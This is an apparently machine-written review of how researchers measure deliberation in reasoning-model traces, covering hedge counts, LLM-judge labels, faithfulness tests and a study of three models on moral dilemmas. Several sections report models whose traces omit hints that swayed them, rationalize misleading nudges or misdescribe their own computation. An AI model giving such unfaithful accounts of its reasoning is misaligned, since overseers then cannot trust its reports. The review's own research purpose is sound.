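# Surface and Substance in Measuring AI Reasoning: When Hedging, Trace Length and Wording Mislead

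## Reasoning traces and what it would mean for one to show deliberation

A reasoning model is a language model that generates a long working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. In a typical trace, the model restates the question, tries an approach, does some arithmetic, and occasionally writes "wait" or "hmm" and goes over a step again. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words, and it reads much like a person thinking aloud.

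People use a reasoning trace to judge how carefully the model worked. Hedges (words such as "perhaps" or "seems" that weaken a claim), repeated rechecking and length all make the work seem careful. These are surface markers, features that a program can count without analyzing the argument. Substantive indicators measure whether the answer was still undecided, whether the model weighed alternatives, and whether a check could have changed the result. A surface-substance gap exists when the markers suggest deliberation but the indicators do not.

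### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. Later steps in a trace can therefore use earlier results, such as an intermediate sum.

Developers get models to write traces in two ways. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company's R1-Zero model learned by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, a program scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring attempts more likely. The program rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

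The arithmetic shows how blunt this signal is. According to DeepSeek-AI's preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 outputs per question, and training gave each output *i* the credit

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the format reward is ignored, each right output gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The credit applies to the whole output, so a decisive step, a wasted step and a stray "hmm" in a right output all get the same credit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies the use of one final reward to supervise many tokens as the method's main problem.

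R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its outputs grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Guo and colleagues interpret that jump as a real change in how the model reasons. The reward could have produced such a change, but it could also have made "wait" more frequent just because the word appeared in outputs that were correct for other reasons.

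The other way is to train on example traces, which the model learns to imitate. For R1, the successor that DeepSeek released as a product, human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further traces to match, and people checked the results. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives user experience as the motive. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The developers acknowledge that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust" and attribute the vividness mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". One of the training examples they print contains the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", so a count of "hmm" in R1's traces partly reflects the style the developers chose.

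### Why the text is not automatically a report

Rewarding a model for right answers can teach it to use its trace when that helps, but it does not teach the model to describe its own computation or guarantee that it uses the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They cut each trace off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full trace. An average difference near zero means that the model would have given the same answer without the trace. During reinforcement learning, this average fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On tasks where the traces ended up uninformative and had little effect on the answer,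 training the model to answer directly, without a trace, improved accuracy by a similar amount.

The same experiments also show when traces do matter. The score rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and a little prior training on good example traces raised it too. Given the size of these models, the result is best read as evidence that rewarding answers can allow traces that don't affect the answer, not as an estimate of how common such traces are in the largest models.

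Experiments with deliberately wrong traces partly support the same conclusion. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on traces unrelated to the problem, and the models still performed well. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that, on grade-school arithmetic, a model trained on swapped traces fell sharply behind models trained on correct ones as the number of operations grew. The content of a trace seems to start to matter when the problem is too long for the model to solve without it.

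### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes practical reasoning as weighing the considerations for and against the alternative actions open to an agent. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* stresses that deliberators presume they are free to take any of a range of alternatives. Both concern a person's own point of view, which nobody can observe in a language model. Measurement therefore has to rely on what the model does rather than on what it presumes. A trace shows deliberation, in this sense, when three conditions hold.

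- The answer is still open. At the point in question the model has not settled, and a different final answer remains a real possibility.
- The model weighs alternatives. At least two candidate answers are in play, and something counts for or against them. Naming a rival and dropping it in the same sentence is not enough.
- A check could change the outcome. The model tests its leading answer in such a way that a bad result would lead it to a different one.

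The wording of the last condition follows *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), in which raters labeled re-checks in traces as strong ("genuine engagement with potential to change direction") or weak (hedging without real reconsideration). The word "potential" is important because counting only reversals would miss every check that the answer passed. An accountant who adds up a column twice and gets the same total has still verified it.

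Openness is a matter of degree, so any study of it needs a stated threshold. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) count a step as consequential if they are 95% confident that it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

In an invented example, the question is whether a price that goes up by 20% and then down by 20% ends higher, lower or the same. Trace A reads: "Hmm, the price is probably lower. Wait, maybe I should double-check that. It seems lower, but perhaps I am missing something. Actually, let me think again. Yes, it appears to be lower." Trace B reads: "Same price. Test with 100: up to 120. 20% of 120 is 24. That leaves 96. Lower."

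Both traces end with the right answer. Trace A has 32 words, with five hedges, a "hmm", a "wait" and an "actually", while Trace B has 17 words and none of these. But Trace A keeps the same answer throughout and mentions no alternative. It also contains no calculation, so none of its steps could have come out differently. Trace B starts with one answer, includes a test that could have confirmed it, and ends with a different one.

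Even so, the wording of Trace B doesn't prove that the model deliberated. The answer "lower" might have been fixed internally before the model wrote "same", in which case the written reversal would not reflect a real change of answer. A researcher could test this by stopping the model after "Same price" and making it answer, or by changing the 24 to 20 and checking whether the conclusion follows the altered sum.

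### Uncertainty, correctness and faithfulness

People easily mistake three other properties for deliberation. One is uncertainty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured it by giving a model the same moral dilemma 15 times and calculating how widely its verdicts spread across five categories, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (an even spread). DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so DeepSeek V3 showed this uncertainty without writing out any deliberation before its verdicts.

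*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stages at which a model has no confident answer from stages at which it holds a confident answer that it later drops. Only the second kind gives evidence of competing candidate answers. Deliberation can also happen without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal states instead of text, and found that it sometimes moved towards one option and then abandoned it for another. On questions with no correct answer, its probabilities stayed spread out.

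Deliberation is also separate from correctness, because a model can recall a right answer without deliberating, or deliberate and still get the answer wrong. Even a valid trace doesn't guarantee a right answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes a question-answering experiment in which correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

Researchers have most often studied faithfulness, which is whether the text states the real causes of the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the standard definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break this into four requirements. The steps must bear on the answer (causal relevance), the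 answer must depend on the steps (causal dependence), the text must leave out no critical cause (completeness), and the reasoning should follow proper standards such as logic (soundness). They treat soundness as less strict than the rest because the model's actual reasoning may have been bad.

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. In experiments that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, although the hint often changed the answer. They also cite a warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

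Deliberation and faithfulness overlap, but they are different properties. A trace that consists of "I recall that the capital is Canberra" may be perfectly faithful but involves no deliberation. A model may also really weigh two options but give an unfaithful trace, omitting that a hint swayed its choice. The two properties are most closely connected through the requirement that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls necessity, which is that changing the trace must change the answer. If a trace fails this test, whatever deliberation took place did not happen through the trace.

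### Three kinds of measurement

The available measurements are counts on the text, judgements of what the text says, and interventions on the model or readings of its internal activations. They differ most in the access they need. The table lists interventions and readings separately because a probe (a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations) needs more access than any intervention.

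| Measurement | Examples | Access it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts on the text | Hedges, certainty words, "wait", trace length | The trace |
| Judgements of the text | Raters or a language model label a re-check strong or weak | The trace, the question and a labelling guide |
| Interventions on the model | Planting a hint; cutting, editing or rerunning a trace | For hints, the prompt; for the others, a way to restart the model partway through a trace |
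| Readings of the model | Probes for the coming answer | Internal activations, so open weights or the developer's help |

If a provider shows only a summary of the trace, counts and judgements both measure the summary.

Counts are easy to compute, and researchers sometimes give them ambitious names. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) computes a "Deliberation Depth" score by counting keywords from three lists, which include "assuming that", "they might feel" and "alternatively". A model can produce all of these phrases after its answer is fixed.

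Judgements capture more, because a rater can see that Trace A never calculates anything. But two raters may disagree, so their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* defines it as (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the share of items on which the raters agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's raters, for instance, agreed on 89.5% of their strong-or-weak labels, but their kappa was only 0.77 because they would have agreed on roughly 54% by chance.

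A high kappa shows that two people read the text alike, but it cannot show that a step had any effect, because they judged only the text. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. In one step, the model wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup and should check again. In a later step, it wrote that the error was perhaps in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look equally serious. The researchers reran the model many times from just before and just after each step and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. The earlier step made no difference to that rate, while the later one, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

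They then asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. Capable models beat a baseline based on how common such steps are, but scored well below the maximum that sampling noise allows. A specially trained model scored close to that maximum on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but far below it on responses that ended in a right one.

Interventions get nearer to the computation, but what they show depends on the method. Rerunning a model from some point in its trace measures how predictable the outcome is from there, not whether the answer is already fixed. A model that multiplies reliably will get from 17 × 24 to 408 on nearly every rerun, but may have no answer to give if someone stops it at the first line. When Du and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses that were likely at every step, including the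 first, to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each rerun includes fresh reasoning, so the figure shows that success was predictable but doesn't show whether the model already had the answer. Making the model answer immediately, or probing its activations, tests that more directly.

Some mismatches between a model's explanation and its computation can't be detected without access to its internals. Barez and colleagues cite work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but its explanation described carrying digits as taught in school. The explanation was coherent and the sum was right, so nothing in the text revealed the mismatch.

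## Three models judging everyday moral conflicts: a case where the measures disagree

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the surface-substance gap its name after comparing three reasoning models on everyday moral conflicts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B used the most hedges, but it was also the quickest to take sides, and its re-checks least often looked capable of changing the verdict. The hedging result holds up fairly well. Other parts of the case are weaker, because trace length and the judgements ranked the models in the same order, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

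### The dilemmas, the prompts and the models

The traces come from a larger study of how easily language models change their moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They produced altered versions using 11 kinds of change, from adding a sentence about the weather to retelling the story in the third person. They then asked four standard models, which write no reasoning trace, who was to blame. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that it needed more information.

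Each reasoning model judged a sample of 1,200 texts: 100 posts in their original wording and 100 examples of each kind of alteration. It judged each text under three prompt formats. One asked for a verdict and then an explanation, and another asked for the explanation first. The third kept the verdict first but moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate block of text that sets up the task. These formats changed the order only within the final answer, since the reasoning trace always came before it.

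The study used four reasoning models, but OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's traces. That left Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (Anthropic's name for its reasoning mode), DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva analyzed 9,831 of the 10,800 traces that a complete run would have produced. Errors account for at least some of the missing traces. For instance, R1 failed on 9.5% of texts when the explanation came first, but on only 0.3% when the verdict came first.

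### How a language model labeled the traces

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash served as an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text, and labeled 9,819 of the traces. One label, early commitment, applies when the model that wrote the trace "takes a verdict direction in the first third of the analysis portion", before considering both parties in a balanced way. Many traces open by retelling the story, so Gemini had instructions to skip any such summary and divide only the rest into thirds. Calling one party "selfish" at the start of the analysis counted as taking a side, and so did a rhetorical question that presupposed blame.

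The other label was verification, in which "the model actively tests its reasoning". Gemini could assign a re-check to one of four types:

- reconsideration, in which the model asks whether its first reaction was fair
- self-correction
- steelmanning, which means building the best possible case for the side the model ends up condemning
- a logic check, such as noticing that blaming the husband for something means blaming the wife for it too

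Gemini also rated each re-check strong or weak, depending on whether it could plausibly have changed the verdict. Hedging alone did not count as verification.

However, the instructions did contain one surface marker, the "wait" in their example of reconsideration ("Wait, am I being too harsh?"). Gemini may therefore have treated "wait" as a sign of verification, which would make the label less independent of wording than it appears. The risk is greatest for QwQ, because Gemini classed 94.8% of that model's verified traces as reconsideration.

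People labeled 99 of the traces, 33 from each model, to check Gemini's labels. They agreed with Gemini on 87% of labels for early commitment (Cohen's kappa 0.71), 89% for whether a trace contained any verification (0.65), and 79% for whether the verification was strong or weak (0.58).

Gemini had the whole trace and the final verdict, so it could have picked up early hints of the conclusion that a reader without the verdict would have missed. The people judging early commitment saw only the summary and the first third of the analysis, yet they agreed with Gemini on 87% of traces. This suggests that hindsight did not drive most of the early-commitment labels.

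### Results for the three models

| Model | Mean words per trace | Early commitment | Any verification | Strong verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 638 | 51.2% | 85.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 420 | 55.1% | 85.5% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 353 | 68.4% | 86.0% | 14.0% |

The three models differed in the quality of their re-checks, but a researcher who recorded only whether a trace contained one would have rated them as equal. Among traces with any verification, Gemini rated the verification strong in about 59% of Claude's traces, 25% of R1's and 16% of QwQ's. Claude's re-checks were also more varied, with self-correction in 21.2% of its verified traces and steelmanning in 19.2%, compared with 1.2% and 3.7% for QwQ.

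Labeling errors could change some of these comparisons. If Gemini disagrees with a person on 21% of re-checks, as it did in the human sample, its strong-or-weak label is doubtful in about 18 of every 100 traces. The 36-point gap between Claude and QwQ would close only if nearly all the errors favored Claude over QwQ. A much milder bias could remove the 7.5-point gap between R1 and QwQ.

QwQ used 3.91 hedges per 100 words, the highest rate of the three models, or about 14 in a trace of average length. A reader who took hedges as a sign of an open mind would have judged QwQ the most open-minded, but it was labeled as taking sides early most often and seriously testing its view least often.

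A separate experiment supports the idea that QwQ's wording understates its confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step of QwQ's traces sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this score with three estimates of QwQ's confidence, based on its internal activations, the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, and how often ten fresh continuations from the same point were consistent with the original step. The decisiveness score averaged 0.628, while the three estimates were 0.813, 0.694 and 0.760. Across five sets of questions, the decisiveness score was lower than the confidence estimate in 14 of 15 comparisons.

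Because the scores come from differently built scales, the size of that difference means little by itself. Comparing QwQ with another model on the same scales is more informative. A smaller model that had learned from R1's traces averaged 0.717 for wording and 0.730, 0.766 and 0.682 for confidence, so its wording matched its confidence much more closely than QwQ's did. The questions came from mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning puzzles, so the result shows that QwQ tends to under-claim on those subjects. It is only a reasonable guess that QwQ does the same on moral questions.

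Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared each trace with the one-paragraph explanation that accompanied the verdict. Hedging was 34% lower in the explanation than in the trace for R1, 31% lower for QwQ and 3% lower for Claude. They call this drop "certainty filtering" and describe QwQ's as the largest, although R1's is slightly larger by their own figures. Someone who reads only R1's or QwQ's explanation sees a more confident text than the trace.

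However, the drop is weak evidence about deliberation. A person who weighs a question properly may well hedge while undecided and stop after deciding. But the same drop would appear if the verdict had been settled from the start and the hedges were a stylistic pattern in the trace. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when the answer became fixed, which the number of hedges does not show.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list trace length among the surface cues that can suggest deliberation where there is little. They describe QwQ as cycling through alternatives with "but wait" interjections that lengthen its traces, yet its traces were the shortest of the three models'. Ranking the models by trace length gives the same order as ranking them by strong verification, and the reverse of their order by early commitment, so anyone judging these models by length would have agreed with Gemini.

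This doesn't make length a good measure, because with only three models, an unrelated measure would produce the same order one time in six. Longer traces also have more room for a serious re-check, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, since Claude's traces were 1.8 times as long as QwQ's and contained strong verification 3.6 times as often. The interjections might still inflate length within QwQ's own traces, but testing that would require comparing long and short traces from the same model.

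### Where in the trace a model takes a side

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured commitment without an LLM judge. A program searched each trace for the first phrase that stated or implied a verdict and calculated

commitment position = (character position of that phrase) / (total characters in the trace).

Positions range from 0, where the model took a side at once, to 1, where it waited until the end. The average was 0.54. Only 8.9% of traces counted as early when the researchers required the phrase to appear in the first 15% of the text. That share rose to 58.2% when they excluded the opening summaries and raised the cut-off to the first third of the remaining text.

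Suppose that a trace has 600 words, the first 240 retell the story, and the model first takes a side at word 330. Its position in the whole text is 0.55, which looks late. Without the summary, the phrase comes at word 90 of 360, a position of 0.25. That is within the first third but would still have been late under the original 15% cut-off. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made both changes together and give no separate figure for either, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from removing summaries and how much from raising the cut-off from 15% to a third.

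Excluding summaries is sensible, because a model can hardly assign blame while retelling the story. A trace with the average position of 0.54 would count as early under the new rule only if the summary took up at least 31% of the text. Researchers who use commitment position should therefore report summary length as well as the cut-off.

The revised share of 58.2% nearly equals the 58.3% of traces that Gemini labels as committing early. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva present this as a sign that the methods align, but the two methods may have picked out different traces. Two unrelated labels with these frequencies would match on about 51% of traces. The methods also seem to differ on QwQ, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe as committing late by its phrasing and early by Gemini's label. They don't break down the phrase-based figures by model, so QwQ's apparent lateness could reflect long opening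 summaries.

Even a correct early-commitment label does not necessarily mean that the model skipped any reasoning. In the previous section's invented example, Trace B began with "Same price", tested that answer with numbers and then dropped it. It would get the label even though it was the better example of deliberation. An early verdict can also be reasonable when the case is one-sided. In the wider study, 55.6% of the standard models' verdicts on unaltered posts blamed the other party, and those verdicts changed in only 8.9% of cases when the researchers altered the text.

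### Stability across prompt formats

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reasoned that a model that really works through a dilemma should reach the same verdict whatever the prompt format. They compared each reasoning model with a standard model from the same company.

| Reasoning model | Same verdict in all three formats | Standard model | Same verdict in all three formats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% |
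| DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.0% | Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6% |
| o3-mini | 78.4% | GPT-4.1 | 58.9% |

Only the Claude and DeepSeek pairs share a base model, and in those pairs reasoning improved agreement by 1.4 and 2.7 points respectively. With about 1,100 texts per model, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly 4 points if the samples are treated as independent, so neither gain is clearly above zero. The Claude pair is the better test of reasoning because the same model ran with its reasoning mode on or off, while R1 had further training that V3 did not. The larger gains for o3-mini and QwQ could come from differences in size or design.

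These percentages also include variation between runs. When the standard models judged identical texts repeatedly, V3's judgments differed 13.4% of the time and Claude's 6.2%, so some disagreement between formats would have appeared even if the format had no effect.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call QwQ the least stable of the reasoning models because 22.9% of its verdicts flipped, compared with 18.7% for R1 and 18.3% for Claude. In the table, however, R1 ranks below QwQ, and its average agreement across pairs of formats is also lower (73.0% against 74.9%). The flip rate may partly measure sensitivity to changes in the story, which could explain the difference. When flips are broken down by type of alteration, QwQ's highest rate, 26.9%, is for trivial edits. If that explanation is right, QwQ was more sensitive to wording and R1 to format, and a claim about stability needs to specify which is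 meant.

A model's verdicts were less stable on dilemmas where it verified its reasoning. Its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time when verification appeared under all three formats, and 76.2% of the time when it appeared under none. Different models also agreed with each other less on dilemmas that prompted a lot of verification (24.6% against 81.7%).

Hard dilemmas probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest when they attribute verification to the ambiguity of the case. The correlation therefore does not show that checking makes verdicts unstable. A careful judge would also check more on hard cases and still be less consistent on them than on easy ones. A better test would compare runs on the same dilemma, some in which the model happened to check and some in which it did not.

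Van Nuenen and Sachdeva nevertheless treat QwQ's instability as support for calling its reasoning "performative". In research on traces, that term usually refers to text that reads as working towards an answer the model already holds with high confidence. Instability across formats can't establish this, because a model that settles on an answer at once in every run, but on different answers under different formats, could have the same agreement rate as a model that is undecided each time.

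### Two figures for verification

The share of traces with verification is 45.8% in the study's main text and 85.6% in its appendix. For QwQ alone, the figures are 63.0% and 86.0%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not explain the difference, which is too large to come from the 12 traces that Gemini left unlabeled.

The human check fits the appendix better. A kappa of 0.65 with 89% raw agreement implies that the raters would have agreed on about 69% of traces by chance. That happens when both find verification in roughly 80% of traces, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both found it in 45.8%, chance agreement would be about 50%. The strong-or-weak comparison also covered 74 of the 99 traces, and all 74 contained verification.

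The choice of figure also affects how to interpret agreement between the models. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, when one model verified its reasoning on a dilemma, the other models did so on the same dilemma 85.2% of the time. That is strong evidence that particular dilemmas trigger verification if it normally appears in 45.8% of traces, but if it normally appears in 85.6%, then 85.2% is what one would expect with no connection between the models.

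The link between verification and unstable verdicts has the same problem. If the higher figure applies, few dilemmas would lack verification under all three formats, and the 76.2% agreement rate would be based on a small group. The figures for strong verification appear only in the appendix, so this conflict does not directly affect them.

### Testing moral answers by intervention

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call their labels substantive, but the labels are judgements of a text, and such judgements can't show that a step affected the verdict. On a mathematics problem, a researcher can at least check whether a re-check found a real error, as in the sign error described earlier. These moral dilemmas have no answer key, so a researcher has no comparable way to confirm from the text that a re-check was useful.

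Forced answering, or cutting off a trace and making the model answer at once, avoids part of the problem. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option, where honesty had a downside such as losing a raise. The paper compared each model's immediate answer with its answer after reasoning. Across several model families, reasoning made the honest option more likely.

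The researchers then forced an answer at the end of every sentence in traces where the immediate and final answers differed. The forced answer sometimes switched back and forth before settling, and it stayed honest for longer stretches than it stayed deceptive. A model's moral answer can therefore remain unsettled while it writes. Because Yuan and colleagues selected cases in which the answer changed, this test doesn't show how often that happens. They also found that being asked to reason could shift a model towards honesty before it wrote anything, so the request itself may partly explain even a real change of answer.

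In another of their tests, which bears directly on labels taken from text, Gemini 3 Flash read traces from Gemma 27B, cut off before the decision became apparent, and predicted what Gemma would recommend. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest but only about 53% when it was deceptive, no better than chance. The shortened traces averaged nearly 1,000 words. Many of them read as balanced reviews of both options, yet Gemma assigned its final recommendation a probability above 0.9. A long, even-handed text can therefore give a reader little idea of what the model will confidently recommend.

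*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of length by testing models that acted against their own moral judgement. Asking such a model to think about what was at stake before acting moved its choice back towards that judgement more than a non-moral task of the same length did. On one model, OLMo-3, simply naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate was imprecise (0.18 to 0.64). OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the allowed 512 tokens in only 8% of runs, so moral reasoning can evidently change what a model does even when the reasoning is incomplete.

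The change need not be an improvement. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), writing out reasoning made models more likely to give in to misleading nudges, such as an appeal to authority or to majority opinion. The researchers classified 500 traces in which a model had given in, and they describe these traces as "rationalization, not deliberation". In 81.6% of the moral cases, the nudge had become part of the reasoning, and in 16.0% the answer did not match the reasoning.

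The classification does not fully support that description. A model that takes a misleading opinion seriously and changes its verdict may still be weighing alternatives, even if it is deliberating badly. The sample also excludes every trace in which a model considered the nudge and resisted it. The categories also cannot show whether the model adopted the suggested answer before or after writing the argument.

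### Newer models

Later work has tested the finding on stability with newer systems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and QwQ-32B, all from 2025. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning switched on and off. Turning it on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. For comparison, repeated runs with identical settings produced different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Reasoning changed the ethical theory a model cited for its verdict more often than the verdict itself, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

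Reasoning did not make the answers more stable under paraphrase. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrased pairs with and without reasoning, and two models went from ten to nine when reasoning was on. Reasoning did help when only a person's demographic details changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten sets without reasoning and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved from two to one. The numbers are small, but the benefit seems to depend on the kind of change a researcher makes to the text.

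Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reasoned far less than Qwen3.5, averaging 33 reasoning tokens per answer compared with 2,639. The 1% figure for Claude may therefore show only that the model barely reasoned, and it is weak evidence of what a long trace would have done.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same problem with settings that request reasoning. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls. Huang asked ten models about 20 dilemmas in opposite forms, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and varied the order and labels of the answers. A consistent model would score 0 on a bias scale from −1 to +1. When models reasoned at length, overall bias moved towards zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. These benefits are larger than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparisons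 would suggest.

More reasoning reduced some biases but not others. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favoring answers because of their place in the list, but it still preferred a particular answer word. The overall bias of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of effort, while its separate tendency to prefer the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A single agreement rate across prompt formats, like the one in the 2025 comparison, could miss this kind of improvement.

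Neither Madur nor Huang labeled traces for early commitment or verification, so the figures for these behaviors still come from the three older models. Labeling newer models' traces the same way is also difficult when providers withhold the full text. In Madur's experiment, Anthropic and OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning, while the host of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 returned it in full. A search for terms from ethical theory, such as "utilitarian", matched every DeepSeek and Qwen trace but only 25 of Claude's 286 outputs. Madur attributes this partly to Claude's habit of paraphrasing moral concepts, so a low keyword count does not necessarily mean the concepts were absent.

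## Counting hedges and certainty words

The finding that QwQ-32B hedged more than Claude or R1 is based on a word count. Researchers can quickly compute such counts for thousands of traces, but the results depend heavily on which words they list and how they search for them. In most experiments, answers with more hedging were somewhat more likely to be wrong. Much of that link seems to come from question difficulty, and the link doesn't show that the model deliberated.

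### From a word list to a score

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words from two lists. Their hedges were "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". Their certainty words were "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". They left out "would" and "should", which in moral texts usually introduce a hypothetical case or an obligation, and "however" and "although", which organize an argument.

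They also considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, so they read 200 randomly chosen occurrences from about 164,000 explanations. Two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were phrases like "It's reasonable to feel upset". None was a true hedge, so true hedges very probably make up less than 1.5% of the uses of these words, and they dropped all three. Reading a sample helps when building a word list, because a word that generally sounds tentative may be used to assert something in the texts being studied.

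The next step is to set the matching rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's program ignored capital letters and matched whole words, so the "may" inside "maybe" did not count separately. For "seem" and "appear" it accepted any ending. This matches "seems" and "appeared", but also "appearance", which would be wrongly counted as a hedge in a dispute about how somebody looks.

To handle negation, the program ignored a listed word if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" appeared in the three words before it. "Not clearly" therefore counts as neither certainty nor a hedge, although it expresses doubt. Because the rule applies only to words after a negation, "could" still counts as a hedge in "she could not come".

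Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quoted text in because quotations were rare in the one-paragraph explanations they designed the lists for. But traces often retell the story, and a repeated line such as "I might have overreacted" adds a hedge that isn't the model's own. Researchers who apply these lists to traces should remove quotations first and count the retelling separately.

Finally, the program divided by length:

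net stance = (certainty words − hedges) / (total words) × 100.

A positive score means the text sounds assertive, and a negative score means it sounds tentative. The program skipped explanations of fewer than 20 words because a single listed word would move the score of a 20-word text by 5 points. A text with five hedges and five certainty words has a net stance of 0, the same as a text with none, so it is safer to report the two rates separately as well.

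Small differences in net stance should also be converted back into word counts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model's explanation of an altered story with its explanation of the original. The largest average change was +0.082, when the altered story was in the third person, and they describe it as a substantial shift towards confident language. The average explanation had about 90 words, so the change amounts to one extra certainty word, or one hedge fewer, in every 13 explanations. The three rejected words occurred between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words, so even the rarest had a frequency about twice the largest change. Including it on the list would have skewed the comparison unless it was equally common in both sets of explanations.

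### A worked example

The following invented explanation has 50 words:

> Your sister clearly broke her promise, and it is reasonable to feel hurt. She might have forgotten, but it seems she never apologized. Wanting an apology is reasonable. She owes you that. It is not clearly your job to fix this, but perhaps she feels ashamed, so you could call.

Under van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rules, the text contains one certainty word (the first "clearly") and four hedges ("might", "seems", "perhaps" and "could"), so its net stance is (1 − 4) / 50 × 100 = −6.

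| Rules | Certainty words | Hedges | Net stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 1 | 4 | −6 |
| "Reasonable" added to the hedges | 1 | 6 | −10 |
| No negation rule | 2 | 4 | −4 |

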